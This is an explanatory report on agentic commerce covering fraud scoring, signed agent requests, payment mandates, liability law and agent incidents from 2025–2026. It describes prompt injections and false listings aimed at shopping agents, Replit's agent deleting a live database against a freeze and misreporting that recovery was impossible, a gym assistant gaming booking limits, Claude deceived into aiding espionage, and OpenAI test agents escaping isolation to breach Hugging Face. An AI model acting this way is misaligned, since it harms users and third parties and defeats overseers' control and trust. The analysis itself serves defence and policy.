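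Two per cent is a plausible share. The British retailer John Lewis said in September 2026 that 2.5% of its searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. Agents may make far fewer purchases than searches. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* quotes an industry observer on OpenAI's decision to scale back checkout inside ChatGPT and leave purchases to shops' own sites and apps.

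The shop might simply stop scoring sessions that look like agents. This works only until criminals find out.

| Shop's approach | Fraud caught | Honest people flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents among its customers | 900 | 9,990 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Scores agents as if they were people | 900 | 9,790 | 12,000 | 4.0% |
| Exempts agents, and criminals don't notice | 900 | 9,790 | 0 | 8.4% |
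| Exempts agents, and half of the criminals use one | 450 | 9,790 | 0 | 4.4% |
| Exempts agents, and all of the criminals use one | 0 | 9,790 | 0 | 0% |
| Scores agents separately, and flags 5% of honest ones | 900 | 9,790 | 1,000 | 7.7% |

The last row assumes that the separate model still catches 90% of fraud, which is optimistic because it has less behaviour to go on. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) offers some support for using such a model. In its simulations, which included stolen agent identities and agents exceeding their permissions, features specific to agents improved detection beyond what ordinary transaction and behaviour data achieved. The simulations don't show how well such a model would work in a real shop.

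A false alert also does more damage when an agent is shopping. A person whose card fails can try another or phone the bank. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* notes that a customer who uses an agent may never see the checkout screen or learn why the order failed. The agent may buy from another shop, and the first shop will never know it lost a sale.

### How an agent can sign its requests

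If a shop treats agents differently, criminals may pose as them, so the shop needs a form of identification that is hard to fake. An agent can state its name in the "user agent" line of a request, but a criminal's bot can state the same name. OAuth normally requires the agent to register first, but a shopping agent may visit hundreds of shops where it has no account.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for this case. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a finished IETF standard (RFC 9421) for signing parts of a web request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Suppose the company's agent wants to order packing tape from a shop it has never used:

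1. The agent's operator, the business that runs the agent service, creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the shop's site and the address of the public key, and it has an expiry time.
3. The shop, or a security service in front of it, fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later visits.
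4. It checks that the signature matches the request and hasn't expired.
5. The shop decides what to do with the visitor. It can let the agent in, limit how many pages it opens, or block it.

The operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because shops recognise the web address and not the key itself.

Someone who obtains a signed request may be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the name of the site, it remains valid for any page and any order at that shop until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. An operator can prevent this misuse by also signing the page address and a digest of the order's contents, but the draft doesn't require it. Christopher Patton, an engineer at Cloudflare, has raised the concern that the signature may not be secure enough unless it is tied to the encrypted connection that carries it.

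Adoption is patchy. *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog, says that OpenAI signs the requests of its Operator agent, that Google is experimenting, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel check signatures. However, Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's Atlas browser among the agents that don't take part, along with Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. According to the blog, the specifications were due to reach the IETF's steering group by 30 April 2026, but the main one was still a working-group draft on 1 September.

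### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses the same signature standard and adds a vetting process and information about the purchase:

1. The agent's developer applies to Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme, which checks whether the agent meets its standards. An approved agent gets its own signing key, as VentureBeat reported.
2. When the agent visits a shop, it signs its request and states its intent. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* explains that this means either looking up details of a specific product or buying it.
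3. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks it with the agent's public key, following Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*.
4. Further signatures can carry information that helps the shop recognise the customer, and payment details.

The third and fourth steps could restore some of what the fraud score lost. If the shop can link the agent to a customer with twenty past orders, it can use her purchase history again. The vetting also gives a small shop a reason to trust an agent it has never heard of.

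Visa limited the first specifications to its own payment network, although it says it wants to work with other standards. There seem to be no public figures on how many shops check these signatures.

### What a valid signature leaves open

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a certain web address signed the request. This is a weaker claim than the one people often make, that a signature proves which operator sent the agent. If the address belongs to a well-known company, the shop can reasonably infer that the company's agent sent the request. But a criminal can set up his own address and sign correctly, just as he can create his own decentralised identifier.

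| Who is at the shop | Is the signature valid? | What could still reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal's bot that claims to be a well-known agent | No | The failed check is enough |
| A criminal's bot with its own new web address | Yes | The address has no history |
| A well-known agent, used by a thief with a stolen card | Yes | The delivery address and the card's past purchases |
| A well-known agent that a doctored web page has hijacked | Yes | An order that doesn't fit the customer |
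| A well-known agent whose customer is the victim of a scam | Yes | The history of the seller or receiving account |

The signature settles the first case, and vetting such as Visa's should help with the second. In the others, the shop or bank has to rely on the signals that remain. A shop that wants proof of what the customer agreed to would also need a mandate.

Banks already know the last case from fraudsters who trick customers into paying. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, explains that the EU's Payment Services Regulation therefore goes beyond identity checks and requires payment companies to monitor transactions and share information about fraud.

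### Fake shops and false sellers

An agent can also fall for a scam. In a purchase scam, the victim pays for goods that don't exist or never arrive. Purchase scams made up 71% of UK cases in 2024 in which fraudsters tricked people into sending money themselves, according to figures from the banking body UK Finance cited by the Payments Association. An agent that chooses where to buy makes the decision that these scams exploit.

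The agent may also see a different shop from the one its customer would see. Agents' fingerprints are more uniform than people's, as *A Whole New World* (2025) explains, so a hostile website can recognise agents and show them content that it hides from human visitors. If the finance manager opened the page to check, she might find nothing wrong.

Microsoft built a simulated market to study how agents buy. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for customers looked for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with agents for the businesses, and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The researchers measured the result like this:

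customer's gain = value of the order × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the items, so a customer who paid the average price for a perfect order had a net gain equal to that price. If she required outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, she lost everything she paid.

When the search tool showed the agents the three best businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains. Agents chose worse when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, total gains in one test fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, and agents tended to accept early offers. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers better. Still,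 a fake seller benefits when agents accept early offers, because it has no stock to check and can always answer first.

The researchers also wrote manipulative business descriptions for the market. Some contained prompt injections, such as a fake emergency notice telling agents not to contact competitors. Others contained only lies: a false Michelin listing, invented reviews, or a claim that nearby restaurants had food contamination. Like a false invoice, these lies contain no instructions, so a defence against injection won't stop them. To catch them, the agent needs evidence from outside the listing, such as the Michelin guide.

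*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which agents both buy and sell. Its hostile sellers are given tactics that include offering items they don't own, exaggerating an item's condition and asking buyers for personal information in free-text messages, which the platform doesn't check. They are also instructed to exploit the good ratings they already have. This is realistic because human fraudsters buy or steal established accounts to exploit their ratings. *ScamWorld* (2026) is a newer environment for testing web agents against online fraud.

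A seller can cheat without impersonating anyone. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes 20 kinds of fraud against agents that pay for online services, and in six of them the seller is who it claims to be. It may deliver a real service from the right website but charge too much, which no identity check would detect. The three-way match on the packaging firm's invoices would catch an overcharge like this.

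Srivastava and Paul found that a widely used security scanner for agents missed all four kinds of fraud that should be visible in an agent's reasoning. It did catch their control, an ordinary jailbreak (text designed to make a model break its rules). The scanner checks for attacks on the model, while the frauds targeted the price or the deal. Both researchers work for Gordon AI, a company in this field, so they have an interest in showing that existing tools fall short.

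In their data, the median payment was $0.007 and one human review cost about a dollar, 143 times as much, so people can't check every payment. For payments this small, the company would have to rely on spending caps and look for sellers whose prices drift upwards. A person can check a £48,000 payment, because even an hour of review costs very little by comparison.

### Criminals with agents of their own

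Criminals can use the same agents as honest customers. A criminal opening bank accounts with stolen identities has to complete a different application form at each bank. A traditional script may fail when a form changes, but an agent can read the new one. Some banks treat pasting as a warning sign, on the theory that applicants can easily type their own name and date of birth, while thieves copy them from a list. Several of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested paste everything, so this signal is no longer reliable. The thief still needs a working phone number, an email address with some history and documents that match the stolen identity, and an agent doesn't make these easier to get when a bank asks for them.

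Agents also make false invoices easier to write. A criminal could have one study a company's website, find out who supplies its packaging and send a convincing bill, then repeat this for a thousand other companies. He could also use an agent to try to manipulate a bank's or shop's support bot into giving him access to a customer's account.

Good measurements of how often any of this happens are hard to find. The figures that companies publish usually count something broader:

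| Figure | Source | Why it doesn't measure criminals' use of agents |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% of web traffic comes from "bad bots" | Thales, which sells bot protection, cited by Fayolle and colleagues | It counts bots of every kind, including simple scripts |
| $40 billion of fraud prevented between October 2022 and September 2023 | Visa, which sells fraud detection, cited by VentureBeat | It counts blocked fraud of many kinds, from before today's agents existed |

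VentureBeat attributes much of Visa's figure to "AI-powered" attacks in which bots test combinations of card numbers until one works. Such a bot doesn't need to plan or understand a website, so the term "AI-powered" is little evidence that agents were involved. Banks' public warnings don't supply that evidence either. Kumari's *As AI agents enter festive shopping, banks warn of fraud* reports that India's Bandhan Bank has warned customers about cloned voices, realistic videos and fake conversations, but gives no number of cases.

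The experiments show only what agents can do. Banks and shops could find out how often criminals use agents this way by recording, for each confirmed fraud, whether an agent placed the order and which one. Agents that sign their requests would be easy to identify. But a criminal who runs Browser Use on his own computer sends no signature, so the shop would have to recognise his agent by how it types and clicks.

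## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly, and what evidence decides it?

When fraud checks miss a bad payment, somebody has to bear the loss. Under payment law, this depends first on whether the customer authorised the payment. If someone else made it without her permission, such as a thief with her card number, it is unauthorised and her bank normally has to refund most of it. If she authorised it, she usually bears the loss unless she has a claim against the seller. A payment by an agent that has permission to pay but buys the wrong thing fits neither category well.

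### How the rules divide losses

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. A consumer whose card is stolen loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and up to $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

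The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by someone to whom the customer gave her card or password, unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable if, for example, a relative or colleague exceeds the authority she gave them. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, applies the same reasoning to AI agents and says it is largely settled whether the customer or the bank bears the loss.

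Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* notes that it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person. A bank could argue that the customer gave her card details to the company behind the agent, which is an organisation.

In the US, Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. A payment is authorised under the regulation if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means the customer's conduct made it reasonable to believe the agent could buy for her, so it may cover an agent that ignored her limits. She can still dispute a purchase that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

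In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the burden of proof is on the bank, and a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough. She normally bears at most €50 of an unauthorised payment in the EU, or £35 in the UK, unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent.

Both also require strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer proves who she is with at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). For an online purchase, the bank must tie her approval to a specific amount and payee. If the bank skips a check that the law requires, she doesn't bear the loss unless she acted fraudulently.

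An agent that shops while its customer is asleep can't supply her fingerprint, and nobody knew the exact amount or payee when she gave the instruction. Exemptions exist, such as those for small payments and for payees she has approved in advance, but they fit badly when the agent chooses the seller. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, asks how payment law's deterministic requirements can hold for non-deterministic systems.

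Under the card networks' own rules, a bank that has refunded a customer can often recover the money from the shop's bank, and in the end from the shop, through a chargeback. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the shop avoids this if it produces enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment.

The company with the supplier-payment agent has less protection than a consumer. In the US, a bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to accept the payment even if nobody authorised it. In the UK, a bank can agree with a mid-sized company to drop several of the consumer protections. The company would therefore probably lose the £48,000 unless it could recover the money from the criminal, the clerk or the agent's provider.

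### A £300 limit and a £340 flight

Suppose a customer asks her agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for under £300. She has stored her debit card with the agent's provider and told the agent to buy without asking again. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for £340. She notices the next morning, the airline refuses a refund, and she disputes the payment with her bank.

| Party | What it can see | What it can prove | What it can't see |
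|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The airline's name, the amount, the time and any authentication | That the payment used a valid card credential | Her £300 limit |
| Airline | The order, the passenger's name and the fare conditions | That it sold the advertised ticket at the advertised price | Her £300 limit |
| Agent's provider | Her request, the pages the agent read and its tool calls | That she set a limit of £300 and the agent exceeded it | Whether she will use the ticket |
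| Customer | Her chat with the agent and the airline's email | What she asked for, if she kept a copy | Why the agent chose this ticket |

The provider's log is the best evidence, but it shows the mistake of the provider's own agent, and neither the bank nor the airline can normally demand it. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, PYMNTS's report on a November 2026 banking conference, likewise reports that banks may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

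In the US, the customer would probably bear the loss, because she gave the agent access to her debit card. In the UK, she can argue that she consented only to payments below £300. The bank can reply that she agreed to let the provider submit payments for her, and that the provider did so in the agreed way.

UK and EU law also give her eight weeks to reclaim certain authorised payments made through a seller. She has to show that her authorisation didn't state the exact amount and that the seller took more than she could reasonably have expected. Her £300 limit plausibly supports the claim, but the bank could also plausibly argue that the agent stated the exact amount, £340, at the checkout.

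A chargeback doesn't fit well either. The usual grounds are that a stranger used the card, the goods never arrived, or they were not as described. Here her own agent used the card, and the airline supplied the ticket it had advertised.

An article on Mondaq calls such purchases "misauthorized". The customer gave the agent some authority, the agent acted through a genuine system and the shop had good reason to accept the order, but the purchase exceeded what she meant to allow. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, similarly distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge. If the law treated the flight as unauthorised, the bank or the airline would bear the loss even though neither had seen her limit. If it treated the flight as authorised, her limit would not have protected her.

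The price broke her explicit instruction, but she never said that the ticket had to be refundable. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* uses a similar example, in which setting a holiday budget doesn't mean the traveller has approved every non-refundable fare within it. The protocol it describes records the terms a shop offered and the agent accepted, and holds unusual or expensive purchases until a person approves them.

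Even the size of her loss is debatable. If a suitable ticket was available for £290, the mistake cost her £50. If every ticket cost more than £300, she would have stayed at home, so she has lost the whole £340 unless she takes the trip.

She could instead claim against the agent's provider. The Mondaq article on authorising agentic payments says existing payment law doesn't settle disputes between a user and a provider whose agent exceeds its authority. The outcome depends largely on their contract, which the provider wrote.

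### The same payment with another cause

Suppose a criminal hid text on a travel website telling the agent to ignore the price limit. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal obtained the customer's card by fraud. But this criminal never had the card, because the customer's agent used it on the criminal's instructions. The bank sees the same £340 payment as before. Unless the provider kept a copy of the page, it may be impossible to prove that the agent was hijacked.

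Or suppose the customer did set a limit of £350, regretted the trip and told the bank her limit was £300. Fraud teams call this friendly fraud, or first-party fraud, because the genuine cardholder makes the false claim. Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, expects agents to make such claims harder to disprove. Shops lose the typing and device data they now use as evidence, and it is unclear whether they would have to prove that they fulfilled the order or that the customer agreed to it. The airline can prove it issued the ticket, but only the provider's log or a signed mandate would show the £350 limit.

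The Paypers reports that Chargebacks911, which handles disputes for shops, recommends recording a customer's permission when she gives it instead of reconstructing it after a complaint. Chargebacks911 sells software for this, but the advice is sensible.

Existing rules deal more easily with a deceptive shop. If a website advertised the ticket as refundable and then refused a refund, the customer can say that she didn't get what the seller described, whether she or the agent chose it. If she used a UK credit card and the ticket cost more than £100, the card company usually shares the seller's liability for a broken contract or a false statement. She still needs proof of what the page said, and the agent may be the only one that read it.

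If the shop is fake, the customer may have nobody to claim against but her bank or card company. The Green Sheet reports that Ask Silver, a scam-detection service, found sites impersonating British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. Her chances of a refund depend on how the agent paid. According to The Straits Times, the six banks that published principles for agent purchases in September 2026 warned that agents might steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

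### How signed mandates work

A mandate, the signed record of what a customer authorised, gives the bank and the shop evidence that doesn't come from the provider's log. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, an open standard designed to work with AP2.

Both rely on digital signatures, which the customer makes with a private key on her phone. The software usually signs a hash, a short code calculated from the data. If someone later changes £300 to £400, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

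In the first version of AP2, a purchase with the customer present works like this:

1. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline signs a cart containing the flight, price and conditions. By signing, the airline commits itself to that offer.
2. The customer's phone shows her the cart. She approves it, for instance with her fingerprint, and the phone signs a hash of the cart and the payment details. AP2 calls the result a cart mandate.
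3. The airline receives the cart mandate as proof that she agreed to this purchase.
4. The card network and her bank receive a separate payment mandate, which tells them that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

She would have seen the £340 on her phone before paying. If she approved it anyway, she would have little ground to dispute the price.

If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs her limits instead, in what AP2 calls an intent mandate. In simplified form, it might contain:

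```
request: return flight to Lisbon, 12–15 March
maximum price: £300
refundable: required
valid until: Friday 18:00
```

Verifiable Intent handles such a purchase with three linked signatures. First, her bank or another provider of card credentials signs a record that links her public key to her card, which happens once, before any shopping. Then she signs her limits together with the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent has found a flight, it signs the final purchase with its key. If the customer is present, she signs the final purchase herself, and the agent doesn't need to sign.

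| | Customer present | Customer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer signs | The final purchase | Limits on a future purchase |
| When she signs | Just before payment | Hours or weeks before payment |
| Who makes the final choice | The customer | The agent |
| What the record shows about the £340 flight | She approved £340 | She allowed at most £300 |

Verifiable Intent also lets the agent show each party only the details it needs. The software adds a random number to each detail before hashing it, and the signature covers the hashes. The agent can then show the airline the travel dates without revealing other parts of the mandate. The airline hashes the dates with their random number and checks that the result is among the signed hashes. Without the random numbers, the airline could work out a hidden detail by hashing likely values and looking for a match.

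With such a mandate, the network could compare £340 with the £300 limit before the money moves and refuse the payment, preventing the dispute. If neither the network nor the airline makes that comparison, the mandate still proves that the agent exceeded the limit, but it also raises the question of whether they should have noticed.

Greenwood's main reservation is adoption, because a shop may have no shared record if neither Google nor Mastercard is involved in the purchase. American Express published its own scheme, Intent Intelligence, in October 2026. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the customer approves an instruction and a budget, and the agent uses a token proving that approval to get a payment credential that replaces the customer's card number. American Express said the scheme had no live integrations yet.

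### What a mandate can't settle

A mandate is most useful when it sets terms that are easy to check, such as "under £300" rather than "good value". If a customer asks for the best flight and gets one with a six-hour stopover, her signature proves only that she asked for the "best" flight. Laurence Booth, chief executive of the payment company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that establishing what customers have authorised in such cases is a challenge for the whole payments industry.

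The agent may also have written the text she signs. If she says "under £300, and I might have to cancel" and the agent leaves out the second part, the mandate will allow a non-refundable ticket. She could correct the text before signing, but people often approve such text without reading it closely.

A customer can also sign a clear and accurate mandate because of false information. Suppose the agent tells her that no flights are left below £300, so she raises the limit to £350. If that was false, her signature is still valid. A doctored web page might have misled the agent, the agent's provider might earn a commission on the more expensive ticket, or the agent might have made an honest mistake. The mandate would look the same in each case, so an investigator still needs the provider's log.

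A hijacked agent can also misuse money without exceeding its limits. If the mandate allows any seller, the agent could pay a fake travel site £299 for a ticket that doesn't exist. A complete record may prove that an agent exceeded its limit, but a law, card rule or contract must determine whether the provider, the bank or the airline bears the loss.

### Who wants whom to pay

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. It sets out five voluntary principles: transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes the banks' complaint that liability is unclear and dispute processes leave out some of the parties.

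InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), in Greek, gives the fullest account of their proposals. The banks want every party to take part in disputes, and they want auditable records of the customer's instructions, authentication and intent. They also want the loss to be borne by the party where the risk or error arose. In the flight dispute, that would probably be the agent's provider. This rule would suit the banks, which often have to refund customers first and then try to recover the money. The principles are not binding, and the banks plan a second paper on how to apply them.

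American Express went further in April 2026, when it promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated intent. However, American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this protection as something the company will offer "in the future".

The published conditions also exclude many of the difficult cases. The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible, and American Express may reject a claim if her intent was subjective, as with "best" or "really nice". The promise seems meant to cover errors such as spending £40 over a recorded £300 limit. Her complaint about the non-refundable fare would be weaker if she had never asked for a refundable one.

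Several large US banks have moved the other way. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab block outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts to move money, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Under JPMorgan's new terms, which apply from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Wells Fargo allows agents but says customers use them at their own risk.

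These terms may matter less than they seem. US law doesn't let a bank use a contract to take away a consumer's rights under Regulation E, so if a court found that a hijacked agent's payment was unauthorised, the bank would still owe the refund. If the regulation already treats the payment as authorised, the new terms change little.

Shops want to rely on orders that look valid. The retailer Target already treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 finance and risk managers at UK online retailers. Most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

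Consumers seem reluctant to take the risk themselves. In a survey by the payment company NMI, cited by ABC Money, 58% of respondents worried that an agent would buy the wrong item and 60% worried that it would overspend. In research by PYMNTS, only 24% said they would let an agent both shop and pay.

Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, said at a conference reported by Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, that a customer who fails to state her limits may have to bear the loss. If she states them clearly and the agent breaks them, he said, the regulated company responsible for the agent may have to pay. At the November banking conference, a New York enforcement attorney also said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

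Their approach seems the fairest for the £340 flight, because the provider can test its agent and stop it from exceeding a limit, while the customer can do little more than state the limit clearly. But it would be hard to apply to a provider with no money or no presence in the customer's country, or to an agent she runs on her own computer.

Regulators have described the problem but not resolved it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed consent for multiple transactions, disputes and liability for errors among the biggest issues, in remarks quoted by Pinsent Masons. The National Law Review reports that US regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and said that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarification. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is reconsidering its open banking rule, including who may act as a consumer's authorised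 representative.

By late November 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on who pays when a customer's agent exceeds its instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to autonomous AI systems. The closest well-known case concerned a seller's chatbot. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

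## Which controls failed in the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Courts haven't settled who pays when an agent causes harm, but several companies have published accounts of damage done by agents or by people holding their credentials. For each incident, the first question is which of the four causes was at work: a deceived agent, stolen access, the agent's own error or misalignment, or a dishonest principal. The other questions are which ordinary control was missing, which was in place but failed, and who noticed the problem.

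### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. From at least 8 to 18 August 2025, a thief used these tokens to copy large amounts of data, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google's investigators found no weakness in Salesforce itself, which accepted the thief's requests because the tokens were valid.

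The thief impersonated the chatbot rather than manipulating it, so a defence against prompt injection would have made no difference. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant traced the intrusion back to 22 March, months before the theft. The thief got into the account where Salesloft kept its source code, then into the cloud systems that held the tokens, and stole them.

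Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline. The thief entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how the company organised its data. On 17 August the thief copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until 23 August, 11 days after the thief got in. It told its customers on 2 September. The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of these tokens but replaced them.

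In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the notice gave no indication that anyone had stolen tokens. A customer who followed the instructions would have locked the thief out without knowing of any reason to check whether data had been stolen.

At least one company stopped the same attack with an old control. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the thief tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta sells identity software and promotes some of it in the post, but the claim is more credible because the setting that blocked the thief is a Salesforce feature.

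Few companies use such restrictions. CyberScoop explains that setting them up takes laborious manual work and help from every supplier in the chain. Okta adds that many cloud services don't offer them.

Okta also recommends DPoP. This thief had reached Drift's own cloud systems, so DPoP would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the private keys for its tokens somewhere the thief couldn't access.

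Least privilege would probably have reduced the loss too. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, which doesn't seem to require permission to export every support case. Cloudflare now advises companies to check that outside applications have only the access they need.

### Rules that nothing enforced

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

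Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's software enforced the freeze. The agent also had direct access to the live data because Replit used one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, but he restored it himself. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up this answer or lacked information about the recovery options. SaaStr calls the answer a lie, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which makes the second explanation plausible. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had panicked, which is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. No attacker was involved, so the deletion was due to error or misalignment, but the published accounts don't show which.

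Backups were the control that worked. The Stack reported that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said users could restore a whole project with one click. He also promised to separate test data from live data, and Replit now gives each published application its own live database. Replit also planned a mode that lets users discuss changes without the agent making any, but SaaStr doubts that this is an enforceable freeze on changes.

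An agent could also get around a rule in an Australian gym's booking system. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

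The Directorate treats the incident as an example of specification gaming, since the assistant got its user what they had asked for. Another customer lost out and had no chance to approve or refuse anything, so the most useful control would have been at the gym. Its system could have refused any booking outside the permitted period and any change to another customer's place, whoever asked.

The Directorate advises users to review and approve what their agents do. That would have helped here if the assistant had described its plan honestly and the user had cared about the other customer. The Directorate also advises businesses to scan their software for weaknesses and authenticate their users properly, which protects the businesses even from agents whose users don't care about others.

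### Lies told to an agent

Users, like outsiders, can deceive an agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed in mid-September. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group claimed to Claude to be a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently.

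The agent's own principal deceived it, so the incident is closer to the dishonest clerk than to the doctored invoice. A company can limit what its payment agent may do, but such a limit is useless when the principal who sets it is the attacker.

Claude's training to refuse harmful requests failed because it depended on judging whether a user's story was true, and no other control required proof. Security testers normally get written permission from the organisation they will attack, and a provider could ask to see it before allowing this kind of work. Such a check would slow down honest testers, and a state-sponsored group might be able to forge the documents.

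Anthropic then banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic also added classifiers to recognise similar misuse, and published its account on 13 November, about two months after first noticing the activity.

In 2026, a customer-support bot let attackers take over other people's accounts. The bot was a confused deputy, because it used its authority to give someone control of an account on behalf of attackers who lacked that authority and were not its principal. The remedy, as with a supplier's new bank details, is for the company to confirm the change through contact details it already has, in a step that the bot can't skip.

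### Agents that left their test environments

AI laboratories rely on isolation to contain the effects of dangerous tests, and in July 2026 that isolation failed at OpenAI.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws, without the safeguards it uses in its products. In its first public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, and most were supposed to work separately. However, they could install software packages through an internal service that had its own internet connection. The agents used this service to exchange messages and to reach the internet.

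The agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
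|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent first reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads the package service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and the agents get back onto the internet |
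| 10–13 July | The agents find credentials for Hugging Face and break in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
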